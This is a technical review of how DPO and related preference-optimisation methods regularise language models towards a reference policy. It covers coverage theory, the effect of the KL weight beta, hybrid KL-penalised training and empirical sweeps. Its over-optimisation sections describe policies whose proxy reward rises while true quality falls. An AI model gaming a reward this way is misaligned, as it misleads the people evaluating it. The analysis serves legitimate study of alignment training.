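DPO has no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss means a higher reward, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) give a conditional guarantee in *The Importance of Online Data*. The condition concerns coverage, meaning how well the distribution behind the training responses covers those that a policy might produce. They assume that the training responses come from the reference policy, and measure coverage by the smallest constant C for which

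$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires one finite C that works for every possible policy, so the reference must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires a finite constant, C_ε, that has to work only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most ε, so C_ε is never larger than C.

Song and colleagues then assume that the learned reward, which is the reward model in RLHF and the implicit reward in DPO, is accurate on average. If its mean squared error over the reference's responses is δ, the policy falls short of the best value of the regularised objective by at most a constant multiple of C√δ. C is the global constant for DPO and the local constant with ε = 2R/β for RLHF, where R is the largest absolute reward the reward model can give.

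The RLHF optimum must score at least as well as the reference policy on the regularised objective, and moving away from the reference can gain at most 2R in reward. The KL penalty therefore can't exceed 2R, which limits the KL divergence to 2R/β. DPO lacks this limit because its implicit reward, β log π/π_ref, has no natural bound. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) likewise finds that DPO with reverse KL can fail under partial coverage and needs the global condition.

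To prove that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues construct a policy whose implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses but which is infinitely far from the reference. Suppose the reference gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and never gives y₃. The policy multiplies the regularised optimum's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ by exp(−s/β) and gives the remaining probability to y₃. The implicit reward of each covered response is then too low by s, if the per-prompt constant is held at its value for the true optimum. If s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, y₃ receives 9.5% of the probability. Because the reference never gives y₃, the reverse KL is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

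The errors on y₁ and y₂ are equal, so they cancel in the margin and the DPO loss is at its minimum. Xu and colleagues' earlier example of a DPO minimiser that PPO cannot produce relied on a unanimous label. This example works with finite rewards, labels that disagree, and an implicit reward that is almost exactly right on every response the reference can produce. It is still a worst case, which gradient descent may never reach.

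### When the reference gives every response some probability

The KL is infinite only because the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so the KL in a real model would be large rather than infinite. If the reference probability of y₃ is e⁻²⁰⁰, the policy that generates y₃ 9.5% of the time has a reverse KL of about 19 nats. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 1.9 units of reward, which could easily exceed what the policy gained by learning to prefer y₁ to y₂.

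A softmax reference satisfies global coverage, but the constant C is too large to be useful. With about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so C is at least 10⁴⁷⁰ and no achievable accuracy would make C√δ small.

The RLHF guarantee has almost the same problem. A policy can follow the reference most of the time but give the reference's rarest response with an extra probability of w. Its KL is at most w log C, where C is the global constant. If w = ε/log C, the policy stays within the KL limit ε, and its largest probability ratio to the reference is at least Cε/log C. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, ε is 100 nats. If C is 10⁴⁷⁰, log C is about 1,082, so the local constant is at least 9% of the global one. The theorem therefore separates the two methods sharply only if the reference gives some responses zero probability, or if the network can't represent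 mixtures like this.

Song and colleagues partly acknowledge this, remarking that a KL bounded by ε still allows a probability ratio as large as exp(ε/π(y|x)) on a single response. For example, a policy could copy the reference 99% of the time and use the other 1% for a response whose probability it has multiplied by e²⁰⁰. Its reverse KL would be only about 2 nats, yet one answer in a hundred would be something the reference almost never produces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, treating local coverage as a separate assumption that a KL constraint does not supply.

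An accurate average reward doesn't rule out such responses either. Suppose the reward overrates one response by 3 units, and the reference gives that response with a probability of 10⁻⁸. This adds less than 10⁻⁷ to the mean squared error. But if the other rewards are similar to each other, at β = 0.1 the regularised optimum gives the overrated response almost every time, about 18 nats from the reference. The calculation is the same for an implicit reward and a reward model. (PPO might escape in practice, because it would be unlikely to sample the response and discover its high reward.)

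### Useful movement onto unseen responses

Counting every possible response separately makes coverage look worse than it may be. A network that has learned what makes one answer better than another can apply it to answers outside the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that is linear in two features. Give y₁ the features (1, 0), y₂ (½, ½) and y₃ (0, 1), with weights of 10 and 1, so that the rewards are 10, 5.5 and 1. If the data compare only y₂ with y₃, a model using the same features can infer that y₁ is better than both. From equal starting probabilities, the optimum at β = 1 gives y₁ about 99% of the time, and both responses in the data become less probable. (The printed example instead puts y₁ and y₂ in the data and has y₃ gain, which contradicts its own rewards.)

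Song and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, drawing 10,000 comparisons from only the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50, yet both DPO and an online method raised its probability, while preferred responses in the data lost probability. The probability of preferred responses can therefore fall even as the policy improves.

They then removed the shared features and treated 500 responses as unrelated, using comparisons that covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the comparisons contained no information about them. This result must depend on details of the training, since plain gradient descent from equal starting probabilities would lower the probability of the unseen responses, as it did for y₃ in the earlier example with one logit per response.

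### The regularisation in an offline loss

The DPO loss does exert some pull towards the reference. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse it in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, which treats DPO, IPO and several other methods as one family of losses, f(βh), with a different convex function f for each. For DPO, f is the logistic loss. Near the reference, where h is small, a second-order expansion gives

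$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\;\approx\;\log 2-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{\beta^2h^2}{8}$$

In the expansion, the linear term rewards a larger margin and the squared term penalises any departure from the reference's odds, in either direction. The approximate loss is lowest at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. With unanimous labels, the real DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin, so the pull back towards the reference exists only in the approximation. IPO's squared loss does have such a minimum. The expansion also shows that DPO needs twice IPO's β for equal regularisation near the reference, when both losses are written in this form.

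The squared term is closely related to the KL divergence. Write h(y,y′) for the difference between the log-ratios of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac14\,h(y,y')^2\right]$$

where the gradient on the right acts on the log-ratios but not on the sampling. (Tang and colleagues have ½ in place of ¼, because their proof loses a factor of two.) Reducing the KL thus amounts to shrinking squared differences in log-ratio between the policy's own responses. An offline loss shrinks the same quantity on stored responses.

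Both penalties are lowest when the policy matches the reference, but a change that reduces one may not reduce the other. Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with a reference made of three bell curves and a policy that is the same distribution shifted sideways. The KL is zero only when the shift is zero. The squared penalty, averaged over data concentrated in three other places, has several local minima, some at shifts far from zero. Gradient descent could settle in one of these and leave the KL large.

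They also tracked the squared penalty and the KL while training a T5 model to summarise text. With a large β, both stayed small and moved together. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and stopped predicting the KL well. The policy starts out identical to the reference, so the stored responses resemble its own at first if they came from a similar model. As training changes the policy's responses, the stored pairs cover fewer of them, and the loss no longer restrains the policy where it has moved most.

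Under the squared loss, where the KL and the penalty were well correlated, the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 32 nats and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of about 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. The KL is about ten times the penalty. If the stored responses had been typical of the policy's own, the KL near the reference would have been about half the penalty, because the penalty is the average of h²/2 and the KL would have been about the average of h²/4. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the policy moved much further on its own responses than on the stored ones, even where the offline penalty worked best.

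The logistic loss produced slightly larger swings in KL than most of the alternatives. Tang and colleagues also found that a single value of β covers a range of KL values as training proceeds, so the distance from the reference depends on the number of training steps as well as on β. When a separate preference model judged quality, it first rose and then fell as KL increased, peaking at a similar KL for all the losses.

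### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Song and colleagues' remedy is to add the missing KL term to DPO and estimate it properly. Their Hybrid Preference Optimization minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with a coefficient λ that is separate from β. (They abbreviate the name to HyPO, as Yuan and colleagues do for their unrelated method of clipping the reference.) Each training step goes as follows:

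1. Draw a batch of stored preference pairs and compute the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Draw prompts from the dataset and generate two new responses to each with the current policy.
3. Compute log π/π_ref for each new response and treat it as a cost. The update makes a response less probable if its cost is higher than that of the other response to the same prompt.
4. Multiply this update by λ, combine it with the DPO gradient and change the weights.

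The new responses need no preference labels or reward scores, so the method avoids training a reward model.

In the three-response example, every policy in which y₁ is 99 times as probable as y₂ has the same DPO loss. Adding the KL penalty with a very small λ selects the one closest to the reference, which is (0.67, 0.007, 0.32), with a reverse KL of 0.47 nats. The penalty rules out putting 99% of the probability on y₃, but the probability of y₃ still rises from 0.20 to 0.32 because the penalty doesn't depend on whether y₃ is a good response.

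Song and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models and β = 0.05. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the results are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hybrid | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Hybrid | 50.5% | 49.0 |

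In this setting, DPO moved the policy far from the reference, although it is supposed to keep the two close. The KL column shows 69 nats, and the summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the divergence was at least 1.3 nats per token. The hybrid method reduced the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger, and both reductions were much bigger than the variation between runs. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, since the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for both methods. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, the hybrid method also limited the further drift that came with overfitting.

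These figures make the theoretical limit of 2R/β look loose. Even with rewards no larger than 2 in absolute value, the limit at β = 0.05 would be 80 nats, which is more than DPO reached without any explicit KL term.

The KL penalty was tiny. With λ = 0.0001, a divergence of 49 nats adds only 0.005 to a loss that starts at 0.69. The penalty can still matter because the DPO gradient shrinks as margins grow, while the KL gradient doesn't.

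For general chat, Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after the hybrid method. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while the hybrid method left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results are weaker evidence about KL because the hybrid run also penalised long responses, and because they report KL only for summarisation.

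The hybrid method is slower than DPO because it generates responses during training. One epoch on the chat data took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO. Its win rate on summarisation was still below PPO's.

### Online and offline training since 2025

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an online method that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The model had to answer in a strict format, which it often broke after DPO training with a low β. The paper attributes this to "tunnel-vision" on the two responses in each pair, while the probabilities of all other responses change without supervision. The result fits the account of stored and fresh samples, but GRPO's reward also included an explicit penalty of −1 for breaking the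 format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

Training a policy on its own fresh samples doesn't necessarily keep it close to the reference. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example where the policy has a single parameter, limited to between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2. Online DPO, which compares pairs of the policy's own responses, pushes the parameter to the limit of 4 and achieves a higher true reward. Online training helps here by finding a better policy, with no sign that it controls the distance from the reference more tightly.

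Chen and colleagues' 2026 method does use fresh samples to control distance, but it handles distance separately from learning preferences. It tries small random changes to the model's output layer and favours those that make preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less. The theoretical version computes the exact reverse KL after each proposed update and rejects the update if the KL exceeds a limit. The practical version samples responses from the current policy, averages their log-ratios per token, and takes smaller steps when this average passes a threshold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this version, which enforces no hard limit. It can slow the policy's drift but has no term that would pull the policy back.

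*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) offers a different explanation for the advantage of online methods. Iterative versions of DPO usually generate new responses and label them with a separate preference model. In Zhang's controlled experiments, this explicit model was a key factor in their advantage over offline DPO. The hybrid method's results are compatible with this explanation. The method adds fresh samples and KL control without a reward model, and it beats DPO but not PPO, which has one. Song and colleagues suggest that PPO's remaining lead may come from a reward model that generalises better than the implicit reward.

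## What happens when the KL weight is varied

Lowering β moves the regularised optimum further from the reference policy, but training can stop long before the policy reaches that optimum. The practical effect of β depends on how it changes the gradient, how long training lasts and how developers choose the final checkpoint.

### Where the loss flattens

β affects the DPO gradient in two ways, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call "scale" and "saturation" in *SP²DPO*. Scale comes from the leading factor β, and saturation comes from the factor σ(−βh).

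The preference probability that the policy has fitted to the pair is σ(βh), so little gradient remains once βh is a few units. A fitted probability of 0.95 needs βh = 2.94, which is a margin of 29 nats at β = 0.1 and 294 nats at β = 0.01. The saturation factor falls as follows:

| Margin h (nats) | σ(−βh) at β = 0.1 | σ(−βh) at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.43 |
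| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.047 |

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, removes most of the scale effect. It divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. If every gradient becomes ten times smaller, so do both of these quantities, and the step stays the same. All pairs start with h = 0, so the first gradients at β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 differ only by a factor of ten, and the two runs take almost identical first steps.

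Rescaling can't undo saturation, because saturation differs from pair to pair. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 30 nats has about a tenth of the weight of a pair with no margin, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy has not yet fitted. At β = 0.01 the two pairs count almost equally, and training keeps widening margins that are already large. (If all pairs saturate together, Adam makes up for part of the decline. Flattening therefore slows it less than it would slow plain gradient descent.)

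### Run length and checkpoint choice

At a small β, the run may end before the loss flattens. Suppose each step widens a pair's margin by 0.1 nats. After 1,000 steps the margin is 100 nats, and the fitted probability is 0.99995 at β = 0.1 but only 0.73 at β = 0.01. In the β = 0.01 run, the learning rate and the number of steps limit the policy's movement more than the loss does. Reducing β further would change little, because the saturation factor would stay near 1/2 throughout the run.

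Choosing a checkpoint by its validation loss, as Liu and colleagues did, sets another limit, but this one loosens as β falls. If all held-out margins have the same size h and the implicit reward ranks 75% of the pairs correctly, the validation loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.75. That margin is 11 nats for β = 0.1 and 110 nats for β = 0.01. With checkpoints chosen this way, β keeps roughly the meaning it has in the regularised objective, as long as the run is long enough to reach the minimum. With a fixed number of steps, a sweep over β partly measures how far the optimiser can move the policy in those steps.

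### Chat models at different values of β

Liu and colleagues, whose sweep produced the ranking accuracies given earlier, also measured the quality of the models' responses. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, has four responses to each instruction. In each pair, the preferred response was the one GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the other three. They trained the models for three epochs in batches of 32, about 6,000 steps.

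The models were supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B (the second is Tulu-2-7B), plus the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Each model served as its own reference policy. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| β | Mistral-7B | Tulu-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
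| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | Not tested | Not tested | Degenerate text |

All three models did best with β between 0.01 and 0.02. Zephyr and Tulu 2, the two open recipes that Liu and colleagues started from, used 0.1. The published Zephyr and Tulu 2 models scored 13.42 and 9.20, close to the new runs at β = 0.1, so a faulty replication doesn't explain the low scores at 0.1.

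The exact location of the peak is uncertain because the benchmark has only 804 prompts. If each were an independent win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for a win rate of 16% and 0.8 points for one of 5%. The gap between 14.03 and 16.25 is therefore suggestive but not conclusive. The Qwen scores hardly differ, apart from the failure at β = 0.001. The dip for Mistral-7B at β = 0.05 is probably noise.

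Tulu-2-7B scored best at β = 0.02. At 0.01 it scored lower than it had before DPO, and at 0.005 it produced degenerate text. Mistral-7B, however, scored best at 0.01. Halving β from a model's best value may therefore be enough to cause a bad result, and the safe range for one model may not suit another of the same size.

### Large changes to a few tokens

Liu and colleagues compared each trained model's token probabilities with the reference model's to find out what goes wrong at low β. They averaged the log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary over the validation set. DPO generally lowered token probabilities, but the largest changes were limited to a small group of tokens. More tokens had large changes when β was smaller.

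Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability. It lost more as the KL weight β fell, and responses became longer. At β = 0.01, Mistral-7B's average response was 75% longer than before DPO.

A modest change in the log-probability of the end-of-response token can have a large effect on length. Suppose a model stops with probability 0.5 after each paragraph, so its responses average two paragraphs. Lowering the log-probability of stopping by 2 nats reduces that probability to 0.068 and raises the average to almost 15 paragraphs. Liu and colleagues use a change of −10 nats to illustrate how extreme the differences can be. That change would make stopping 22,000 times less likely, so the model would practically never stop.

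Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. The direction of the KL is part of the reason. In the paragraph example, the reference continues half the time at each possible stopping point, so a policy that almost always continues has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats there. DPO's loss has no explicit reverse-KL penalty, and even if one were added, it would be small at any one position, although it would add up over a long response.

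### Over-optimisation

Lowering β improved Liu and colleagues' models up to a point and then made them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already seen a similar pattern in RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model on its labels. While optimising a policy against the second model, they tracked the policy's score from the gold model. Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward can lower true quality even while the measured reward rises, which they call over-optimisation.

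The same thing happens in DPO, even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that is zero once βh reaches 1. They used seven values of β for each loss and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four checkpoints during the single epoch of training and again at the end.

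For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference increased. Smaller values of β led to larger final KL. With the weakest constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while KL kept rising. In terms of distance from the reference, a low β and a short run can therefore partly substitute for a higher β and a longer one.

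Gao and colleagues' law fits these results surprisingly well. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. Used for win rates, it halved the error of a quadratic curve in KL. If R stands for the gain over the reference, setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. At four times the KL of the peak, 61% of the gain is left, and at 7.4 times none is. But a quadratic in d fits about as well, so the data don't single out this formula, and these ratios depend on it.

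IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same β and over-optimised less. Part of the difference in KL arises because the two losses define β differently. Near the reference, DPO needs twice IPO's β for equal regularisation, so IPO is more tightly constrained at equal β. Comparing win rates at equal KL is fairer, and in that comparison the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

Model size mattered more than the choice between DPO and SLiC. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL than larger models and started to get worse almost immediately. A β chosen on a small model to save computation may not suit a larger one.

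Length explains some of the decline but not all of it. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the loss, the relation between KL and win rate changed, but over-optimisation remained and may have worsened. They also found that length alone predicted more of the variation in the log-ratio in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. This need not conflict with the longer responses that Liu and colleagues found at low β, because how long responses are and how well length predicts the log-ratio are different measures. A tightly constrained policy may learn little except a slight preference for length, while a loosely constrained one writes longer answers but also learns many other things.

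The usual training statistics, loss and implicit reward accuracy, had no clear relationship with the win rate within a given model size. As preferred responses lost probability (likelihood displacement), the win rate rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues' rule of choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is reasonable for comparing values of β, but it may miss the checkpoint that produces the best responses.

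### Random seeds and the path of training

The DPO loss on finite data has many optima, so two runs that end with the same β could settle on different policies. Pollanen's experiments come closest to testing this directly. They start from three base models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B) and use 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run lasts 200 steps with four pairs per step and trains only a small set of added weights.

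Pollanen scored the models on 14 fixed probes, three about logic. Each probe compares the per-token log-probability of a correct answer with that of a wrong one, so a positive score means the model favours the correct answer. For Mistral-7B, the average logic score was −0.65 at β = 0.001, close to zero around 0.01 and −0.38 at 0.1. It was positive at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but slightly negative at 0.009. Pollanen interprets this as a narrow "logic-positive pocket" with sharp edges, similar to a phase transition.

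The evidence that the pocket has sharp edges is weak. At β = 0.006, the logic scores of five runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13 (variance 0.016). The positive scores in the pocket are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, so a different seed could easily change their signs, as Pollanen acknowledges. The broader rise and fall is several times larger than this variation and is more likely to be real. A positive score also does not mean that the model had learned logic. At β = 0.01, two of the three logic probes were negative, but one large positive score outweighed them.

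The other two models behaved differently under the same recipe. Llama-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and changing the learning rate by a factor of 20 did not help. Across the sweep, the score fell as the DPO preference margin rose, with a correlation of −0.91, so choosing β by the size of the margin would have selected some of the worst Llama models on these probes. Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

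The test of path dependence compares two ways of reaching β = 0.01 with Mistral-7B. One group of runs trained at 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. Averaged over five seeds, the scores were:

| Probes | 0.01 only, 200 steps | 0.02 then 0.01, 400 steps | p-value, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
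| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Pollanen calls this hysteresis, meaning that exposure to a higher β does damage that a later reduction cannot reverse. But the second path also had twice as many steps, and the experiment has no group that trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps, so extra training alone could explain the lower scores. This is a serious possibility, because Rafailov and colleagues found that their loosely constrained models got worse during a single epoch.

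The damage explanation is also less natural because a higher β, which Pollanen calls higher "alignment pressure", pulls the model more strongly towards the reference. The second path therefore began with the tighter constraint. A stronger pull might still do harm through some effect of optimisation, but that would be a different explanation from "over-alignment".

The statistical evidence is also limited by the small number of seeds. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume normally distributed differences, gives p = 0.0625 for logic. This is the smallest p-value possible in a two-sided test with five pairs, and it means all five seeds moved in the same direction. Results also vary a lot between seeds on some probes. In the main sweep, the single run at β = 0.01 scored +1.25 on sycophancy, while the five runs here with the same settings averaged −0.75.

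The experiment therefore shows that two runs with the same final β can produce different policies, but not that they reached different optima. After only 800 or 1,600 pairs, the runs may not be near an optimum. A stronger test would train both for the same number of steps, continue until the loss stopped changing, and compare policies with equal loss.

### Long responses and single decisions

The β values recommended by sweeps from 2025 and 2026 range from 0.002 to 5. Output length accounts for some of this variation. A margin of 29 nats makes the choice practically certain when the output is a single yes-or-no answer, but when spread over two 200-token responses it changes each token's probability only slightly on average.

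In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) grouped human annotators by how often they labelled tweets as sexist, then trained one model per group to imitate its labels with a "yes" or "no". After supervised fine-tuning, the models matched their groups closely. DPO at β = 0.1 then exaggerated the differences between the groups. The model for the group that labelled the most tweets sexist said yes to 95.3% of tweets, compared with 63.5% for its annotators. The model for the group that labelled the fewest said yes to 1.5%, compared with 21.5%.

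When β was increased to 0.5, the three models disagreed on 72.5% of tweets, down from 93.9% but still far more than the 45% before DPO. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a stronger KL constraint can't prevent the overshoot, and that the data must include preferences shared by all the groups. Adding pairs that reflect these shared preferences reduced disagreement to 34.5%.

Their conclusion may be right for the values they tested, but a β of 0.5 does not strongly constrain a one-word answer. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 22% and the preferred answer in the data is "no". At β = 0.5, reaching a fitted preference of 0.95 requires the log-odds of "no" over "yes" to rise by 5.9 nats, which reduces the probability of "yes" to 0.08%. Limiting the rise to 1 nat at the same fitted preference would take a β of 2.9. The data would still be a problem, because the pairs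 came only from tweets on which the groups disagreed, and each pair had a single label, so the loss pushed the fitted preference towards certainty.

*Antislop* (2025), which aims to remove overused phrases from a model's writing, reports a similar result for training on single tokens. Its preference data cover the token at which any of 1,000 banned items would begin or continue. On Gemma-3-12B, DPO at β = 1.0 lowered writing quality by less than 1% but suppressed only 74.7% of the banned items. At 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01, quality fell markedly. None of these values gave both strong suppression and undamaged writing, whereas the paper's own token-level method suppressed 94.4% with almost no loss of quality.

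In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) trained a small network, not a language model, to decide which documents to retrieve for an insurance decision, choosing among 11 actions at each step. Accuracy rose from 79.5% at β = 0.5 to 85.5% at 1 and 92.0% at 3. They attribute the gain to the stronger KL constraint, but the number of epochs also rose, from 500 to 1,000 to 2,000, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of β. Simple imitation of the data had already reached 92.0%, which suggests that the lower settings damaged a good starting policy. However, the DPO policy at β = 3 made the same decisions as the imitation policy with about half as many retrievals.

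Output length alone doesn't determine which β works best. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), the model labels pairs of sentences as paraphrases or not, which again requires only a very short output. The best β was 0.2, with only modest differences between values. Every pair had a correct label, and a classifier can become extremely confident without losing accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues needed their models to reproduce uncertain human judgements, so overconfidence was itself an error.

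Detecting machine-written text is an even clearer case where distance from the reference does no harm. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) uses DPO-style training to make a language model's probabilities separate human from machine writing. On the training set, the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.949 at β = 0.05 to 0.854 at β = 0.95. On the validation set, the gap between the two kinds of text fell from 7.37 to 0.48, a 15-fold decrease for a 19-fold increase in β. This is close to the inverse proportion that saturation predicts, although the gap is not exactly the margin h. The paper concludes that KL regularisation is counterproductive for this task, which is convincing because the model never has to generate text and so doesn't need to preserve the reference's ability to write.

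### Noisy labels and fresh responses

How far a policy should move also depends on how reliable the labels are. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), the model being trained judged its own responses, and the paper suggests that many of its choices were close to arbitrary. At β = 0.1, DPO solved 5.06% of problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, at β = 5, solved 13.56%, still less than supervised fine-tuning. With the ordinary DPO loss, fitting a preference probability of 0.95 at β = 5 requires a margin of only 0.6 nats, so most of the improvement may have come from preventing DPO from changing the model much.

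This agrees with the theory on single labels, which push the margin up even when the two responses are equally good. A large β makes this push fade early, but it also limits what the model can learn from correctly labelled pairs, so better labels would be preferable where developers can get them.

Online DPO can work best with much smaller values of β, because the policy receives labels on its own new responses as it changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used language models as judges during training and a separate "gold" judge for evaluation. The best gold rating rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested. On the usual Elo scale, a model with that advantage would win almost 99% of comparisons. The rise was not perfectly steady across values of β, but gold ratings improved along with the training judge's ratings, with no sign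 of over-optimisation.

The runs lasted only about 260 steps, so they provide little evidence about longer training at β = 0.002. The smoothed KL values at the two peaks were 0.061 and 0.887. If these are nats per response, even the run with the lowest β stayed far closer to its reference than Song and colleagues' offline runs, which ended 45 to 69 nats away. In that case, the low β would have allowed a policy that was barely moving to move a little more. The paper warns against using the values to define a safe distance.

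Another online method worked best with a β in the middle of the range tested. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested three values over three rounds of training, and β = 0.03 gave the best final results on general knowledge, school mathematics and chat. The method adds a bonus for exploring new responses, and the researchers changed its weight along with β to keep the product of the two constant, so the best result reflects both settings.

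### Small differences and other measures

In some tasks β makes little measurable difference. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) trained Mistral to write nursing notes and found average perplexities of 14.20 at β = 0.01, 13.98 at 0.05 and 14.12 at 0.1, with standard deviations of almost 3. The paper recommends 0.05 because only that setting differed significantly from supervised fine-tuning after correction for three tests. But this doesn't show that 0.05 is better than the other two values, since no test compared the DPO models with each other and their averages are nearly the same.

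Truthfulness seems only slightly sensitive to β as well. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident hallucinations, false answers that a model gives with high certainty, over 22,267 questions. DPO produced 1,595 at β = 0.20, 1,630 at 0.10 and 1,701 at 0.05. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy also grew as β fell, which fits the idea that a lower β permits more extreme probabilities. But a fourfold increase in β removed only 6% of the confident hallucinations, so a higher KL weight would not be enough to fix the problem.

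On mathematical reasoning, *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that a higher β made training steadier and allowed a larger learning rate, while a lower β reached higher peak accuracy. The theory suggests this trade-off between stability and peak performance. Choosing β by the best checkpoint alone will tend to favour low values, and choosing it by the last checkpoint will tend to favour high ones.

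### Length normalisation and default values

The original DPO paper's default KL weight of 0.1 has remained in use. Zephyr and Tulu 2 used it in 2023, Mohammadi and colleagues used it in 2026, and *The Alignment Paradox* calls it the default. *Learning from Saturated Data* cites Geng and colleagues (2025) and Lambert and colleagues (2025) as further cases where DPO needed much stronger regularisation. Comparing such values requires care, because some losses divide each response's log-probability or log-ratio by its length.

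If the two responses both have L tokens, a length-normalised loss with weight β_norm multiplies the total margin by β_norm/L. This gives a simple conversion:

$$\beta_{\text{effective}}=\frac{\beta_{\text{norm}}}{L}$$

In a length-normalised loss, a β of 5 acts like an unnormalised β of 0.1 for responses of 50 tokens and 0.02 for responses of 250 tokens. A β fifty times the default of 0.1 may therefore be a weaker constraint than the default. When the two responses in a pair differ in length, no single conversion exists, because normalisation changes their relative weight as well as the overall scale.

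*Harnessing Negative Signals* also trained with SimPO, which divides each response's log-probability by its length, at β = 2 and β = 10. For 200-token responses, these values correspond to 0.01 and 0.05 per nat of total log-probability. The run at β = 10 stayed stable for longer but had a slightly lower peak on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The two runs also had different learning rates, so β may not explain the whole difference. SimPO's β sets the point where the loss flattens, as DPO's does, but it isn't a KL weight because SimPO's loss doesn't measure distance from a reference model.

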